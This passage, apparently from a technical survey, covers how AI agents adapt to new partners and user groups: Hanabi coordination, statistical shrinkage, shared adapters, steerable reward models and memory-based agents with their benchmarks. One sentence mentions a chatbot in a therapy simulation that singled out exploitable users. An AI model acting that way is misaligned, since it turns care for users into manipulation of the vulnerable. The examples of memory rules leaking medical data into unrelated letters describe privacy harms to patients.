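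where C is the upper limit for that partner. They set C to 25, the maximum score in the game. An agent that scored 5, 10, 15 and 20 in four games would have a regret of 100 − 50 = 50. One that scored 12 every time would have a regret of 52. The totals are almost equal, although the first agent is improving quickly and the second is not improving at all. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also report the scores at different points during adaptation.

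The choice of partners matters too. The researchers used partners that could each score highly with somebody, since adapting to a random player would be a poor test of coordination. They measured the partners' diversity as

D = 1 − (average cross-play score between the partners) / 25

If the partners averaged 5 points when playing with one another, for example, D would be 0.8.

The study included *off-belief learning* (OBL), a leading method for zero-shot coordination. OBL trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed policy, initially a random one, had chosen them, which prevents the agent from assuming that those moves follow a secret agreement. All the agents, however they were originally trained, then adapted as independent Q-learners while their partners stayed fixed.

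Simple independent learners adapted to some partners as fast as the OBL agent. With the most diverse partners, both started at the same score, but the simple learner was ahead after 20,000 games, and OBL overtook it only after 200,000. With the less diverse sets of partners, OBL was behind the other agents after 20,000 games, but it had started from a much lower score. OBL reached a higher final score than the others in the main comparison, although the partners there included another OBL agent, which gave it an advantage.

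Good zero-shot coordination therefore did not guarantee fast adaptation. Agents trained by shuffling card colours, another zero-shot method, also ended with lower scores than similar agents trained without shuffling.

None of these agents adapted quickly by human standards. They typically needed millions of games to adapt well, and even with careful tuning they still needed thousands. If each game took ten minutes, 20,000 games with a human partner would take more than four months without a break.

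The choice of training settings had a large effect on adaptation:

- The best learning rate was about 0.0001, slightly above the original 0.0000625. Much lower rates produced little adaptation, while rates that were too high could overshoot.
- Smaller batches helped a simple learner adapt to an OBL partner. When the roles were reversed, a moderate batch of about 256 worked best.
- Using 20 parallel processes to generate games worked better than the original 80, because the agent made more updates per game. With only five or ten, adaptation became worse again, perhaps because the stored games were less varied.
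- A smaller replay memory generally helped. When the simple learner adapted, about half the original size was best, while the OBL agent did best with the smallest memory in the test.

The researchers tuned these settings only for performance with the new partner. A smaller replay memory, for example, might speed up adaptation but also discard games with earlier partners sooner. They did not measure how much the agents forgot.

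### Later tests with unfamiliar partners

The closest recent counterpart to the training sequence in Lifelong Hanabi is in *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent with eight successive partners in Overcooked, a game where players make and deliver soup together. Some partners followed simple scripts, such as carrying only onions, and others had learned their own ways of playing. Plain training led to sharp forgetting after each switch. Online EWC and a similar method kept much more of the earlier learning and reached higher average scores.

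This supports the Hanabi result that weight protection can help when partners change. Giving the network a separate set of outputs for each partner helped the protected agents further but did not help the unprotected agent, which kept overwriting the weights used for all partners. Separate outputs also require the agent to know which partner it is playing with.

In another test, Tomilin and colleagues changed the kitchen layout instead of the partner. They measured scores relative to the best score one player could get alone. Ordinary EWC scored 1.60 after 10 kitchens and 0.23 after 100, while online EWC scored 1.55 and 1.45. The ordinary version had accumulated so many penalties that it could learn little more. In Lifelong Hanabi, even the online version did not weaken old penalties over time, and the main test had only five partners. The ranking of methods there may therefore not hold for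 an agent that meets a hundred partners.

The older scores with unseen agents are no longer a good guide to what is possible in Hanabi. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent by self-play, with the game and its possible moves described in text. The agent played about as well with independently trained agents of its own kind as with copies of itself, and it also cooperated well with agents trained with other methods. Situations that differ only by a swap of colours look very similar in text, which probably makes the agent less likely to develop arbitrary colour codes. Self-play can therefore produce an agent that plays well with unfamiliar partners, although the earlier Hanabi experiments might suggest otherwise.

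In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested agents with partners that imitated people. They trained these partners on 101,096 two-player games from an online Hanabi site, then improved them by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. The scores below are average scores for the two-player game, where the maximum is 25.

| Agent | Score with human-like partners |
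|---|---|
| OBL | 21.04 |
| Trained with an imitation of human players | 19.41 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the human conventions explained | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the explanation | 5.43 |

OBL did very well here without any human data, but in the 2023 study it played poorly with many self-play agents. How well it coordinates with unfamiliar partners depends heavily on who they are. The human-like partners also came from one community that shares similar conventions, so they represent only some human players.

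The population-trained agent learned with 144 saved versions of 36 self-play agents, yet it scored far below OBL. Training with many partners is evidently not enough by itself. But Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent, and its training partners may have been too unlike people.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, had a median score of zero in the two-player game, even with the conventions explained. It did better in the three-player game, with averages above 14, but each result came from only 100 games. The model is also old by current standards.

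More recent language models still have trouble with arbitrary conventions. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a simpler game in which one player sees either a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can signal by switching a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to show the animal directly. If the players haven't agreed on what the light means, showing the animal is the better choice.

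The models often invented a code instead. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the signal for a dog. GPT-5.2 gave up points to show the animal in about 75% of tests, but in only 5% when the instructions said its partner was an identical copy. It seemed to rely on the copy using the same code, but its choices were too inconsistent for that to work.

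More capable models did not reliably avoid the problem. Some small models made the safe choice more consistently than much larger ones. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose it more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2 did. Language models failed in similar ways when tested in a small version of Hanabi. For example, one player assumed that every card mentioned in a hint was safe to play, but its partner had not meant that.

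Hayler and colleagues also gave both players a short set of written principles that told them to avoid arbitrary conventions. This reduced failures in six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. But where the players could have established a convention during the game, the principles made them too cautious to do so. The researchers left adaptation over repeated games for future work, so their tests do not show whether a language-model agent that had learned one partner's conventions would misread the next partner.

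## Separating what all groups share from what belongs to one

An agent that stores one partner's conventions as facts about that partner alone could avoid misreading the next partner. But it would then have to learn the next partner's conventions from scratch, even those the two partners share. Statisticians face the same tradeoff when they estimate an average for each of several groups, and they distinguish three approaches.

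With *complete pooling*, the agent combines all the groups' data into one estimate. With *no pooling*, it keeps a separate estimate for each group, based only on that group's data. *Partial pooling* also gives each group its own estimate but pulls it towards what all the groups share, most strongly when the group has supplied little data.

### The one-number model with known groups

The earlier one-number model kept a single estimate of how long answers should be. Suppose the assistant now knows each user's profession. Let x̄ be the average preference of the n users it has seen from one profession, and μ̂ the average across professions. Let σ² be the variance among users within a profession and τ² the variance among professions. The partially pooled estimate is

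Bx̄ + (1 − B)μ̂, with B = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it shrinks the distance between a group's own average and the common one. B would be close to 0 (complete pooling) if professions barely differed, and close to 1 (no pooling) if they differed enormously. In the one-number model both variances are 1, so a group's own average gets half the weight after one observation, 91% after ten and 98% after fifty.

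For a new profession, the average squared error is

B²/n + (1 − B)²(1 + v)

where v is the error in μ̂ itself. After 20 professions with 50 observations each, v is 1.02/20, or 0.051. Before any data from the new profession, B is 0 and the error is 1 + v. The table compares the three approaches after those 20 professions.

| | Familiar group, 50 observations | New group, no data | New group, 1 observation | New group, 10 observations |
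|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| No pooling | 0.02 | no estimate | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Partial pooling | 0.02 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

With a single estimate, a learning rate of 0.1 gave an error of 0.05 for the current group but 2.03 for the previous one. Partial pooling gives 0.02 for both. Most of that improvement comes from keeping separate estimates, since they achieve it without pooling too. With partial pooling, the electricians' data can affect the nurses' estimate only through μ̂, which has a weight of 2%. Pooling also gives a better start with a new group, but that advantage is almost gone by the tenth observation.

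After learning from G professions, the agent has an error of 1 + 1.02/G on a new group before seeing any data from that group. This error falls from 2.02 after one profession to 1.20 after five and 1.05 after twenty, approaching 1, the error it would have if it used the true common mean.

These results rest on three assumptions:

- The agent knows which group each user belongs to, both when it learns and when it answers.
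- The groups resemble random draws from one distribution, so the earlier ones are a fair guide to the next.
- Each group's preferences stay the same after the agent has learned them.

The agent also needs the two variances. It can estimate them, but three professions are weak evidence of how much professions differ.

### How people learn from several partners

People who repeatedly describe an odd shape to the same partner soon shorten the description. "The upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" can become "martini" within a few rounds. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which a new listener arrived after six rounds. The speakers went back to long descriptions, so they had evidently learned "martini" as a name that worked with one person. A model that treats all partners as one (complete pooling) cannot explain this change,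 and a model that learns about each partner separately (no pooling) cannot explain how a whole community comes to share a word.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that people pool partially. In their model, a speaker has beliefs about what words mean in the community, Θ, and about what they mean to the current partner, φ. After observing the partner's behaviour, D, the speaker updates both:

P(φ, Θ | D) ∝ P(D | φ) × P(φ | Θ) × P(Θ)

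The first factor measures how well a set of meanings explains what this partner did. The second measures how plausible those meanings are for a member of the community, so it pulls beliefs about a partner towards the common language. The third represents prior beliefs about the community. The speaker can attribute an unusual word to one partner if only that partner uses it, but if several partners use it, the word more likely belongs to the community's language.

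*Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the model that is very close to the one-number model. It gives every pairing of a word and an object a strength, which varies among partners with a variance of 1 around the community's value. In one simulation, a listener chose between two objects and met a new partner every four trials. Every partner used the same words. The listener's first guess was right 50% of the time with the first partner and about 75% with the fourth.

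The researchers tested the theory on 92people recruited online, whom they put in 23 networks of four. Each person played with the other three in turn. The speaker saw which of four abstract figures was the target and described it in a chat box, and the listener had to pick it. Each pair played 16 trials, swapped roles after every four and saw the correct answer each time. A coloured avatar showed when the partner had changed.

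Partial pooling predicted three effects, and all three appeared. Descriptions became about a sixth shorter with each round of the four figures. They lengthened by roughly half when the partner changed. The first description for each new partner was nearly a fifth shorter than the first one for the previous partner. (These fractions are calculated from the reported regression coefficients, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms.) Listeners' accuracy followed the same pattern, although the drop at each change of partner was only just significant.

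Players who were not currently paired also used increasingly similar words, while agreement within pairs stayed high. In simulations of complete pooling, agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% after the first change of partner, because agents kept using their previous partner's words. People showed no sign of such a drop, though the measure was lenient, since a single shared content word counted as agreement.

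Practice could also explain part of this, because a person who kept entirely separate expectations for each partner but got better at describing shapes would also give shorter first descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues reply that members of the same network converged on similar descriptions while different networks converged on different ones, which general practice would not produce. They accept, however, that the experiment did not fully separate the two explanations.

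The distinctions people need to make also affect which words they come to share. In a second experiment, pairs used 16 invented words to identify eight objects, such as squares in two shades of blue. Some pairs always had to distinguish between very similar objects, and others never did. Afterwards, people who had needed to make these distinctions reported an average of 0.04 words that covered two objects, compared with 2.3 for the others. The theory predicts that a fine distinction will enter the common language only if people need it with many partners. The electricians' names for particular cable faults would therefore stay in the electricians' own part of the assistant.

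### Shared weights and private adapters

In a neural network, the shared weights can play the role of μ̂, and an adapter for each user or group can hold the difference. Training can then minimise

sum over groups of [loss of group g with weights W + D_g] + ½λ × sum of ‖D_g‖²

where W is the shared part, D_g is group g's adapter and λ discourages large differences. With a single weight and a loss of half the squared distance, this gives exactly the shrinkage formula if λ is σ²/τ². In practice, developers often train the shared model first and then fit each adapter separately, starting from zero.

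LoRA, the usual adapter, saves space by restricting the form of D. A layer of a language model may contain a table of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin tables, for example 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers. An adapter that changes 64 such layers contains 4.19 million numbers.

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, asked how much of a user's adapter is specific to that user. They trained private adapters for between 49 and 101 users on each of four tasks. An adapter can change a layer's output along 4,096 independent directions. They took the 32 directions that mattered most in one set of users' adapters and measured how much of the other users' changes lay along them. Those 32 directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the changes' squared size, compared with 0.78% for 32 random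 directions.

Random directions are an easy standard to beat, since adapters for the same task are bound to have something in common. For a stricter comparison, the researchers shuffled the training examples among invented users and trained adapters on the result. The directions from these adapters still captured 37.7% to 53.6% of the energy in the real users' changes. Keeping each person's examples together added only 14 to 21 percentage points, so most of the overlap has little to do with individual people. Energy measures the size of a change, not its usefulness, so the third to nearly half that lay outside the shared directions could include much of what makes a user distinctive.

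LINEUP trains a bank of 32 small adapters on many users at once. It uses a new user's history to select candidates from the bank, then activates four of them for each request. For that user, it trains only a code of eight numbers, which controls a shared correction to the model's internal activity. Training starts from a guess based on the user's history and penalises movement away from that guess. This is shrinkage towards a starting point that differs from user to user.

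It was tested with Llama-2-7B, an old and fairly small language model, on six tasks from LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. The table shows one measure for each task. For product ratings, this is the average error, so lower is better. The last three rows show word overlap with what the user actually wrote.

| | No personalisation | Past records added to the prompt | Private adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
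| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Sorting news (accuracy) | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Predicting product ratings (error) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Writing headlines | 0.161 | 0.175 | 0.192 | 0.197 |
| Writing titles of papers | 0.413 | 0.444 | 0.466 | 0.494 |
| Rewording tweets | 0.471 | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.551 |

LINEUP had the best average on all 12 measures in the study, although some of the leads were tiny. On the news-sorting task, it beat the next-best method by 0.004, less than the variation among its three runs. Private adapters did worse on that task than adding past records to the prompt.

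Most of LINEUP's personalisation came from selecting the right shared adapters for each user and request, and the individually trained part contributed little. In film tagging, selection alone gave an accuracy of 0.634. Adding the initial guess at the code raised it to 0.639, and training the code raised it to 0.645.

LINEUP was more accurate than a private adapter at sorting news, and the gap was larger with full user histories (0.822 to 0.801) than with one past record (0.806 to 0.793). This does not quite match the shrinkage formula, which predicts that the advantage of sharing will fade as a user supplies more data. Shared adapters therefore seem to do more than make up for scarce data, perhaps because LINEUP can change its mixture for each request while a private adapter stays the same.

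### Reward models with adjustable weights

An agent can also learn what different people want before it learns how to behave. A *reward model* predicts which of two behaviours a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the agent. A *steerable* reward model has settings that adapt it to one user.

One approach infers a *user embedding*, a list of numbers that places the user among others. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) does this from a fixed number of the user's choices, and its training data must show which choices came from the same person. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose a method called P3L that can manage without that information:

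1. A network turns each recorded behaviour into a vector.
2. For every comparison, the program subtracts the rejected behaviour's vector from the preferred one's.
3. It finds the few directions along which these differences vary most, and keeps each direction and its opposite.
4. A new user makes some comparisons. Each direction receives a weight proportional to exp(average log-probability it gives to the user's choices).

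The score of a behaviour is then the weighted sum of its positions along these directions. Suppose one direction favours long answers and its opposite favours short ones. If a user always picks the long answer, and the first direction gives those choices a probability of 0.88, the weights will be 0.88 and 0.12. They would be the same after one such choice as after a hundred, because the formula uses an average. A shrinkage estimate would give the user's choices more weight as they accumulated, so P3L uses the idea of a shared structure but doesn't adjust for small samples.

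Kalra and colleagues tested the method in simulated control tasks. In a kitchen task, each simulated user wanted a robot to do one thing, such as open the microwave or move the kettle. The table shows how often each reward model predicted a user's choices, and how often a robot trained on its scores did what the user wanted.

| Reward model | Choices predicted, 2 kinds of user | Choices predicted, 4 kinds | Robot's success, 2 kinds | Robot's success, 4 kinds |
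|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 50% | 55% | 27% | 0% |
| VPL, identities known in training | 50% | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| P3L, identities known in training | 100% | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| P3L, anonymous training data | 90% | 72% | 33% | 5% |

When two kinds of user wanted opposite things, the single model predicted their choices no better than chance. VPL did no better, and Kalra and colleagues report that it tended not to use its user embedding. Without user identities, P3L predicted choices almost as well as with them, but the robot's success rate fell from 66% to 5% with four kinds of user. Developers who checked only the predictions would have missed most of the loss in performance caused by anonymous data.

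In a task where a robot arm reached for one of four goals, the researchers also left one kind of user out of training. After 30 comparisons from a user of that kind, P3L correctly predicted 100% of the remaining choices when its training data identified the users and 94% when it didn't, while VPL predicted 42%. But these simulated users each cared about a single goal, whereas real users combine several aims and sometimes contradict themselves.

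### When the group label is wrong

An assistant that mistakes an electrician for a nurse does worse than one that treats her group as unknown. In the one-number model, the error is 2.02 if the assistant uses the nurses' estimate and 1.05 if it uses the common mean.

The assistant can reduce this risk by weighting each estimate by the probability that it applies. Suppose it is 70% sure that a user is a nurse and has no idea what her profession is if she isn't. Using only the nurses' estimate gives an average error of about 0.6, while putting 70% of the weight on that estimate and 30% on the common mean gives about 0.5. As the assistant becomes less sure, this mixture approaches complete pooling, so it never does much worse than having no label.

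Sui and colleagues' results suggest that adapting a model to one user with another person's history can be useless or harmful. They measured whether small corrections inferred from past records would reduce the model's loss on new requests. Corrections from a user's own records helped in both film tagging and news sorting. Corrections from another person's records did not reliably reduce loss in film tagging, and on average they would have increased it in news sorting. When LINEUP chose from a random set of its shared adapters for each user, rather than from a set based on the user's history, film-tagging accuracy fell from 0.634 to 0.497.

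Wrong labels in the training data cause a more lasting problem. If 10 of the 50 records filed under "nurse" came from electricians, the nurses' estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the electricians. This adds 0.08 to an error of 0.02, and more records with the same share of mistakes would not reduce the added error.

Labels can also go out of date. Suppose a nurse's login passes to an electrician and the assistant keeps averaging. After 50 observations from the electrician, the estimate is halfway between the two professions, and its error for the electrician is about 0.5. If the assistant had started a new estimate, the error would be 0.02.

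Hawkins and colleagues allow for partners who change by giving less weight to older observations. In their simulations, each step back in time multiplies an observation's weight by 0.8, which amounts to a constant learning rate of 0.2 in the one-number model. Within 50 observations, the nurse would have almost no effect on the agent's estimate, but the error for a user who had not changed would be about 0.1 instead of 0.02. The agent therefore still has to trade stability against plasticity within each group's estimate.

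### Several groups at once, and very small ones

A hospital electrician belongs to both a profession and a workplace, and may need advice that fits both. One solution is to add the effects of profession, workplace and individual to the common mean. If electricians want answers 0.8 units longer than average and hospital staff want them 0.5 units shorter, the first guess for a hospital electrician is 0.3 units longer. This method works only if the effects are additive, and it would not tell the assistant whether the electrician's question about "discharge" concerns a battery or a patient.

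Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding levels to the model for subcommunities, which might explain why people switch between ways of speaking. The experiment with four-person networks did not test this, since each player belonged to only one small community.

Choosing shared parts for each request avoids assigning people to a single group. In Sui and colleagues' analysis, differences between requests from the same user accounted for 83% of the variation in which directions were useful for film tagging and 61% for sorting news. Accuracy in film tagging fell from 0.634 to 0.585 when LINEUP ignored the request and relied only on the user's history. A user's profession is therefore a useful clue to what they need, but the request itself may be a better one.

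On average, shrinkage improves estimates most for very small groups, but it can worsen them for unusual ones. With two observations, the average error is 0.34 with partial pooling and 0.50 without. But if a profession with two observations has a true average 3 away from the common mean, shrinkage pulls its estimate a third of the way back and raises its error to about 1.2, compared with 0.50 from its own observations alone. With 50 observations, the pull is almost harmless.

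The assumption that all groups come from one distribution can also fail. If professions fall into two clusters, one where people want very short answers and one where they want very long ones, the agent should move its estimate for each profession towards the mean of the nearer cluster instead of the mean of all professions.

### Storing and protecting the private parts

A private adapter with 4.19 million numbers, stored at two bytes each, needs 8.4 megabytes. Twenty adapters, one per profession, would need 168 megabytes, but adapters for a million users would need 8.4 terabytes. LINEUP stores a 16-byte code for each user. Sui and colleagues calculate that LINEUP needs less total storage than private adapters from the 17th user onwards, and they estimate that 1,024 users would need 151 megabytes with LINEUP and 8.6 gigabytes with private adapters. LINEUP also needs each user's history, or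 a numerical summary of it, to select its shared parts, and the 16 bytes do not include this data.

A small code leaves less to protect, but it is still personal data. Sui and colleagues note that histories, codes and shared components all need access controls. Anyone who obtained a user's code and the shared model could run the personalised version and study that person's preferences. The same information could help an agent single out exploitable users, as the chatbot in the therapy simulation did.

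Separate parts make some requests easier to meet. If a nurse asks the company to delete her data, it can remove her records and her adapter without touching anyone else's. But whatever her records contributed to the shared weights remains, and removing it may require retraining.

Retraining the shared part may also leave the stored private parts no longer fitting it. A private adapter is a correction to particular shared weights, and a user's code works only with the shared correction it controls. The company can freeze the shared part, which then learns nothing from new groups, or refit every private part after an update, which requires keeping the users' data.

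## Agents that adapt through stored notes while their weights stay fixed

A company can also keep the model's weights fixed and let the assistant store notes. A correction can then take effect in the next conversation, and because notes are text, a new model can read them as they are. But a language model can use a note only if the note is in its *context*, the text the model reads before it answers. An agent with thousands of notes therefore has to choose which ones to read, and if it chooses poorly, it can fail a group even though it still has that group's notes.

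### Writing and finding notes

The simplest systems keep full transcripts of earlier work in the context until it is full. Others compress this history. The model may rewrite a notepad after each step, save short facts in a database to search later, or store *skills*, which are procedures or small programs it can run again.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for designing such systems, argues that a separate store changes the stability–plasticity problem without solving it. New notes do not overwrite weights, but they can push old notes so far down the search results that the agent stops seeing them, which the paper calls *functional forgetting*. For example, suppose each search returns ten notes, and nurses have stored four about discharging patients. If electricians then add ten notes about electrical discharge that match the word "discharge" better,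 a nurse's question may retrieve none of the nurses' notes, even though they are still stored.

An old lesson helps only if it is still in the stored notes, the search finds it, the agent uses it, and using it improves the result. Developers can check the first three conditions by reading the notes and the agent's records. These checks are much harder when lessons are stored in weights.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

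Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this kind of learning with simulated bank customers. They work for the company that develops the memory system they used. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded only if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. There were 97 tasks, and the agent attempted all of them once before it repeated any, for four attempts at each. Every attempt followed the same cycle:

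1. During the conversation, the agent searches its notes for similar cases.
2. Afterwards, it learns whether it succeeded. In one version of the experiment, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure.
3. It writes one rule in the form "WHEN this situation arises, THEN do this". If it failed and received no correction, it may record only what to avoid.
4. It rates the notes it retrieved, which affects their rank in later searches.

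The last column below shows how often the agent succeeded again on its next attempt at a task it had just solved.

| Model and feedback | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved again next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no notes | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Mistral Large, verdict only | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Mistral Large, verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no notes | 24.8% | 40 | – |
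| Claude Sonnet 5, verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 | 83% |

Mistral Large learned more from corrections than from verdicts, but it repeated its successes less reliably with corrections. The two rates of repeated success cover different tasks, though, because corrections also let it solve some that it otherwise never solved. Of the 13 tasks it could solve without notes, it still solved 11 with verdicts and 10 with corrections. These losses could be due to chance, although Tablan and colleagues think the model may occasionally misapply rules in situations that look alike.

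The notes remained useful when another model read them. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, a higher rate than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes. A company that replaces its model could therefore keep much of what the old one learned.

The experiment favoured learning because the same tasks recurred and the feedback was always right. Real users may thank an assistant that has failed, as the simulated shoppers did in Kongsilp's experiment, and the assistant would then save its mistake as a rule.

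### A ward's rule reaches the legal department

Suppose a hospital uses the office assistant on its wards and in its legal department. A nurse corrects a letter, and the assistant writes a rule: WHEN a user asks for a discharge letter, THEN attach the patient's medication list. The rule works on the wards for months and gets good ratings.

A hospital lawyer then asks for a discharge letter for a former patient who has paid off a debt. The request matches the rule's wording and the rule has high ratings, so it comes first in the search. The assistant attaches the medication list to a letter for a debt-collection agency. The rule is still right for the wards, but its WHEN part doesn't specify which kind of discharge it applies to.

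When the lawyer complains, the assistant could change the rule to "never attach a medication list", but the nurses would get incomplete letters. This is the same interference that occurs when two groups share a weight. Deleting the rule would force the nurses to teach it again. Adding a second, equally general rule would leave two contradictory notes, and small differences in wording could decide which one the assistant follows. The best repair is to limit the old rule to patients going home and write another for debts, but this works only if the assistant can tell the two kinds of request apart.

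*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends recording the *scope* of each stored item, meaning which users, groups or tasks may use it. The survey also describes related failures. An agent can reuse a skill from one success where it no longer fits, follow an old summary over fresh evidence because the summary ranks higher in the search, or reveal one user's private information to another.

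### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents improve with experience. It has six tasks, each a series of problems with a hidden structure that the agent can discover as it works through them. Most of the series switch between *variants*.

| Task | Problems | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in Python software | 19 | The agent moves from one project to another |
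| Answering questions about an undocumented database | 40 | Halfway through, some tables and columns change |
| Mapping the channels in a radio band | 90 | More channels become active in each of three stages |
| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Five studies measure different variables |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Different shops and irrelevant data appear |
| Playing poker | 120 | Opponents with three fixed styles take turns |

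These variants are changed environments, not human populations. The poker opponents come closest to groups, but they are programs with fixed rules.

To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers ran each system twice on the same problems. The *stateful* run kept its earlier experience, and the *stateless* run started each problem afresh. They define

normalised gain = (average stateful score − average stateless score) / (maximum score − average stateless score)

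Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 on the database questions without experience and 0.551 with it. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or 43.6%.

The next table gives average gains, with 95% confidence intervals, and the cost of one run, both across all six tasks. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem.

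| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

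Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the transcripts works better than dedicated memory systems. That holds for ACE and for the notepads with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a notepad had a slightly higher gain than full transcripts (9.4% against 6.2%), and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched full transcripts at almost the same cost. Transcripts also have an advantage in series this short, since an assistant with years of conversations could not fit them all into its context.

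The benchmark did not include systems that update their weights, so it cannot show whether notes work better than adapters or fine-tuning.

### How the benchmark divides the gain

The researchers split the normalised gain into two parts that add up to the whole:

stability part = share of problems that come first in a variant × average gain on those problems / (maximum score − average stateless score)

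plasticity part = share of later problems × average gain on those problems / (maximum score − average stateless score)

On the first problem after a switch, the agent can use only its earlier experience, but on later problems it can also use what it has just learned about the new variant.

In an invented series of 20 problems, ten in each of two variants, an agent without experience averages 0.4 on every kind of problem. With experience, it averages 0.5 on the first problem of each variant and 0.7 on the other 18. The stability part is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.02, and the plasticity part is 0.9 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.45. Even perfect answers to both first problems would raise the stability part only to 0.10, because they make up a tenth of the series. One of them is also the first problem of the run, when the agent has nothing to remember.

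By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system. Full transcripts and Claude Code gained mostly through plasticity. ACE and GPT-5.4 with full transcripts showed almost no stable learning, so nearly all their improvement came from repeated problems within a variant.

This "stability" mostly measures how well old experience transfers to something new, rather than the ability to keep serving an earlier group, because the first problem after a switch usually belongs to a variant the agent has never met. Only the poker schedule returns to earlier variants, by bringing back old opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable learning on average, but its notes misled it badly in poker, where it won about 202 big blinds (the game's standard stake) less over 120 hands than it did without any memory. With full transcripts, it won 23 more than without memory,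 a small gain compared with the uncertainty.

Two records show what went wrong in other cases. In the furniture task, an agent received a score of 0.945, decided that it had forecast too many king-size beds for New York, and predicted flat sales. When the next score was 0.936, it switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year. It overreacted to each new result, much as the one-number model does when its learning rate is too high. In the survival task, an agent had to estimate outcomes for 28 patient groups that the current study lacked the variables to identify. Earlier studies had included those variables, but the agent decided that the 28 groups did not apply and gave them all the same estimate.

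### Whether the order of experience matters

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks in two orders, and the agents' ranking changed. A benchmark with one fixed order can therefore favour a system by accident.

Their main experiment varied the kind of experience. They first estimated which tasks help one another by giving three language models one task as an example and measuring how it affected their scores on another. Each agent then attempted a test task with no stored notes, practised on five helpful tasks and attempted the test again. It repeated the test at intervals during 100 further tasks, of which 70% were either helpful or harmful. The tests did not change the agent's notes.

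On programming tasks, an agent that simply retrieved similar past transcripts forgot more when its tasks were mostly harmful than when they were mostly helpful, but it also gained more over its score before any experience, 5.1 points against 0.7. Its test scores fell below its score after practice by an average of 18.1 points with mostly harmful tasks and 11.5 with mostly helpful ones. The reported figures imply that the five practice tasks had raised its score by about 20 points in the harmful condition and 6 in the helpful one, so it had more to lose in the harmful condition.

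AWM, an agent that stores reusable workflows, shows clearer evidence of harm. Practice slightly lowered its score in both conditions. Its later scores averaged 4.7 points below the starting score when the tasks were mostly helpful and 8.4 points below when they were mostly harmful. On tasks that required software tools, however, seven of the eight agents forgot slightly less after harmful experience. Estimates of what helps or harms based on a single example may not apply well to a long history.

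The best kind of note also depended on the type of task. AutoSkill, which saves skills, averaged 73.9% in the mostly helpful programming series, compared with 70.2% for the same model without memory, but did slightly worse than no memory on the tool tasks. Clin, which stores short cause-and-effect lessons, showed the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues then added a filter that limits which stored items may influence each new task, and it reduced forgetting in every agent they tried it with.

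### Results with newer models

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests more recent models on 120 series of office and professional work, each with five levels. The agent must pass one level to reach the next, and it keeps its notes from one series to another. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the series. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 33.2% of the levels with GPT-5.6 Sol.

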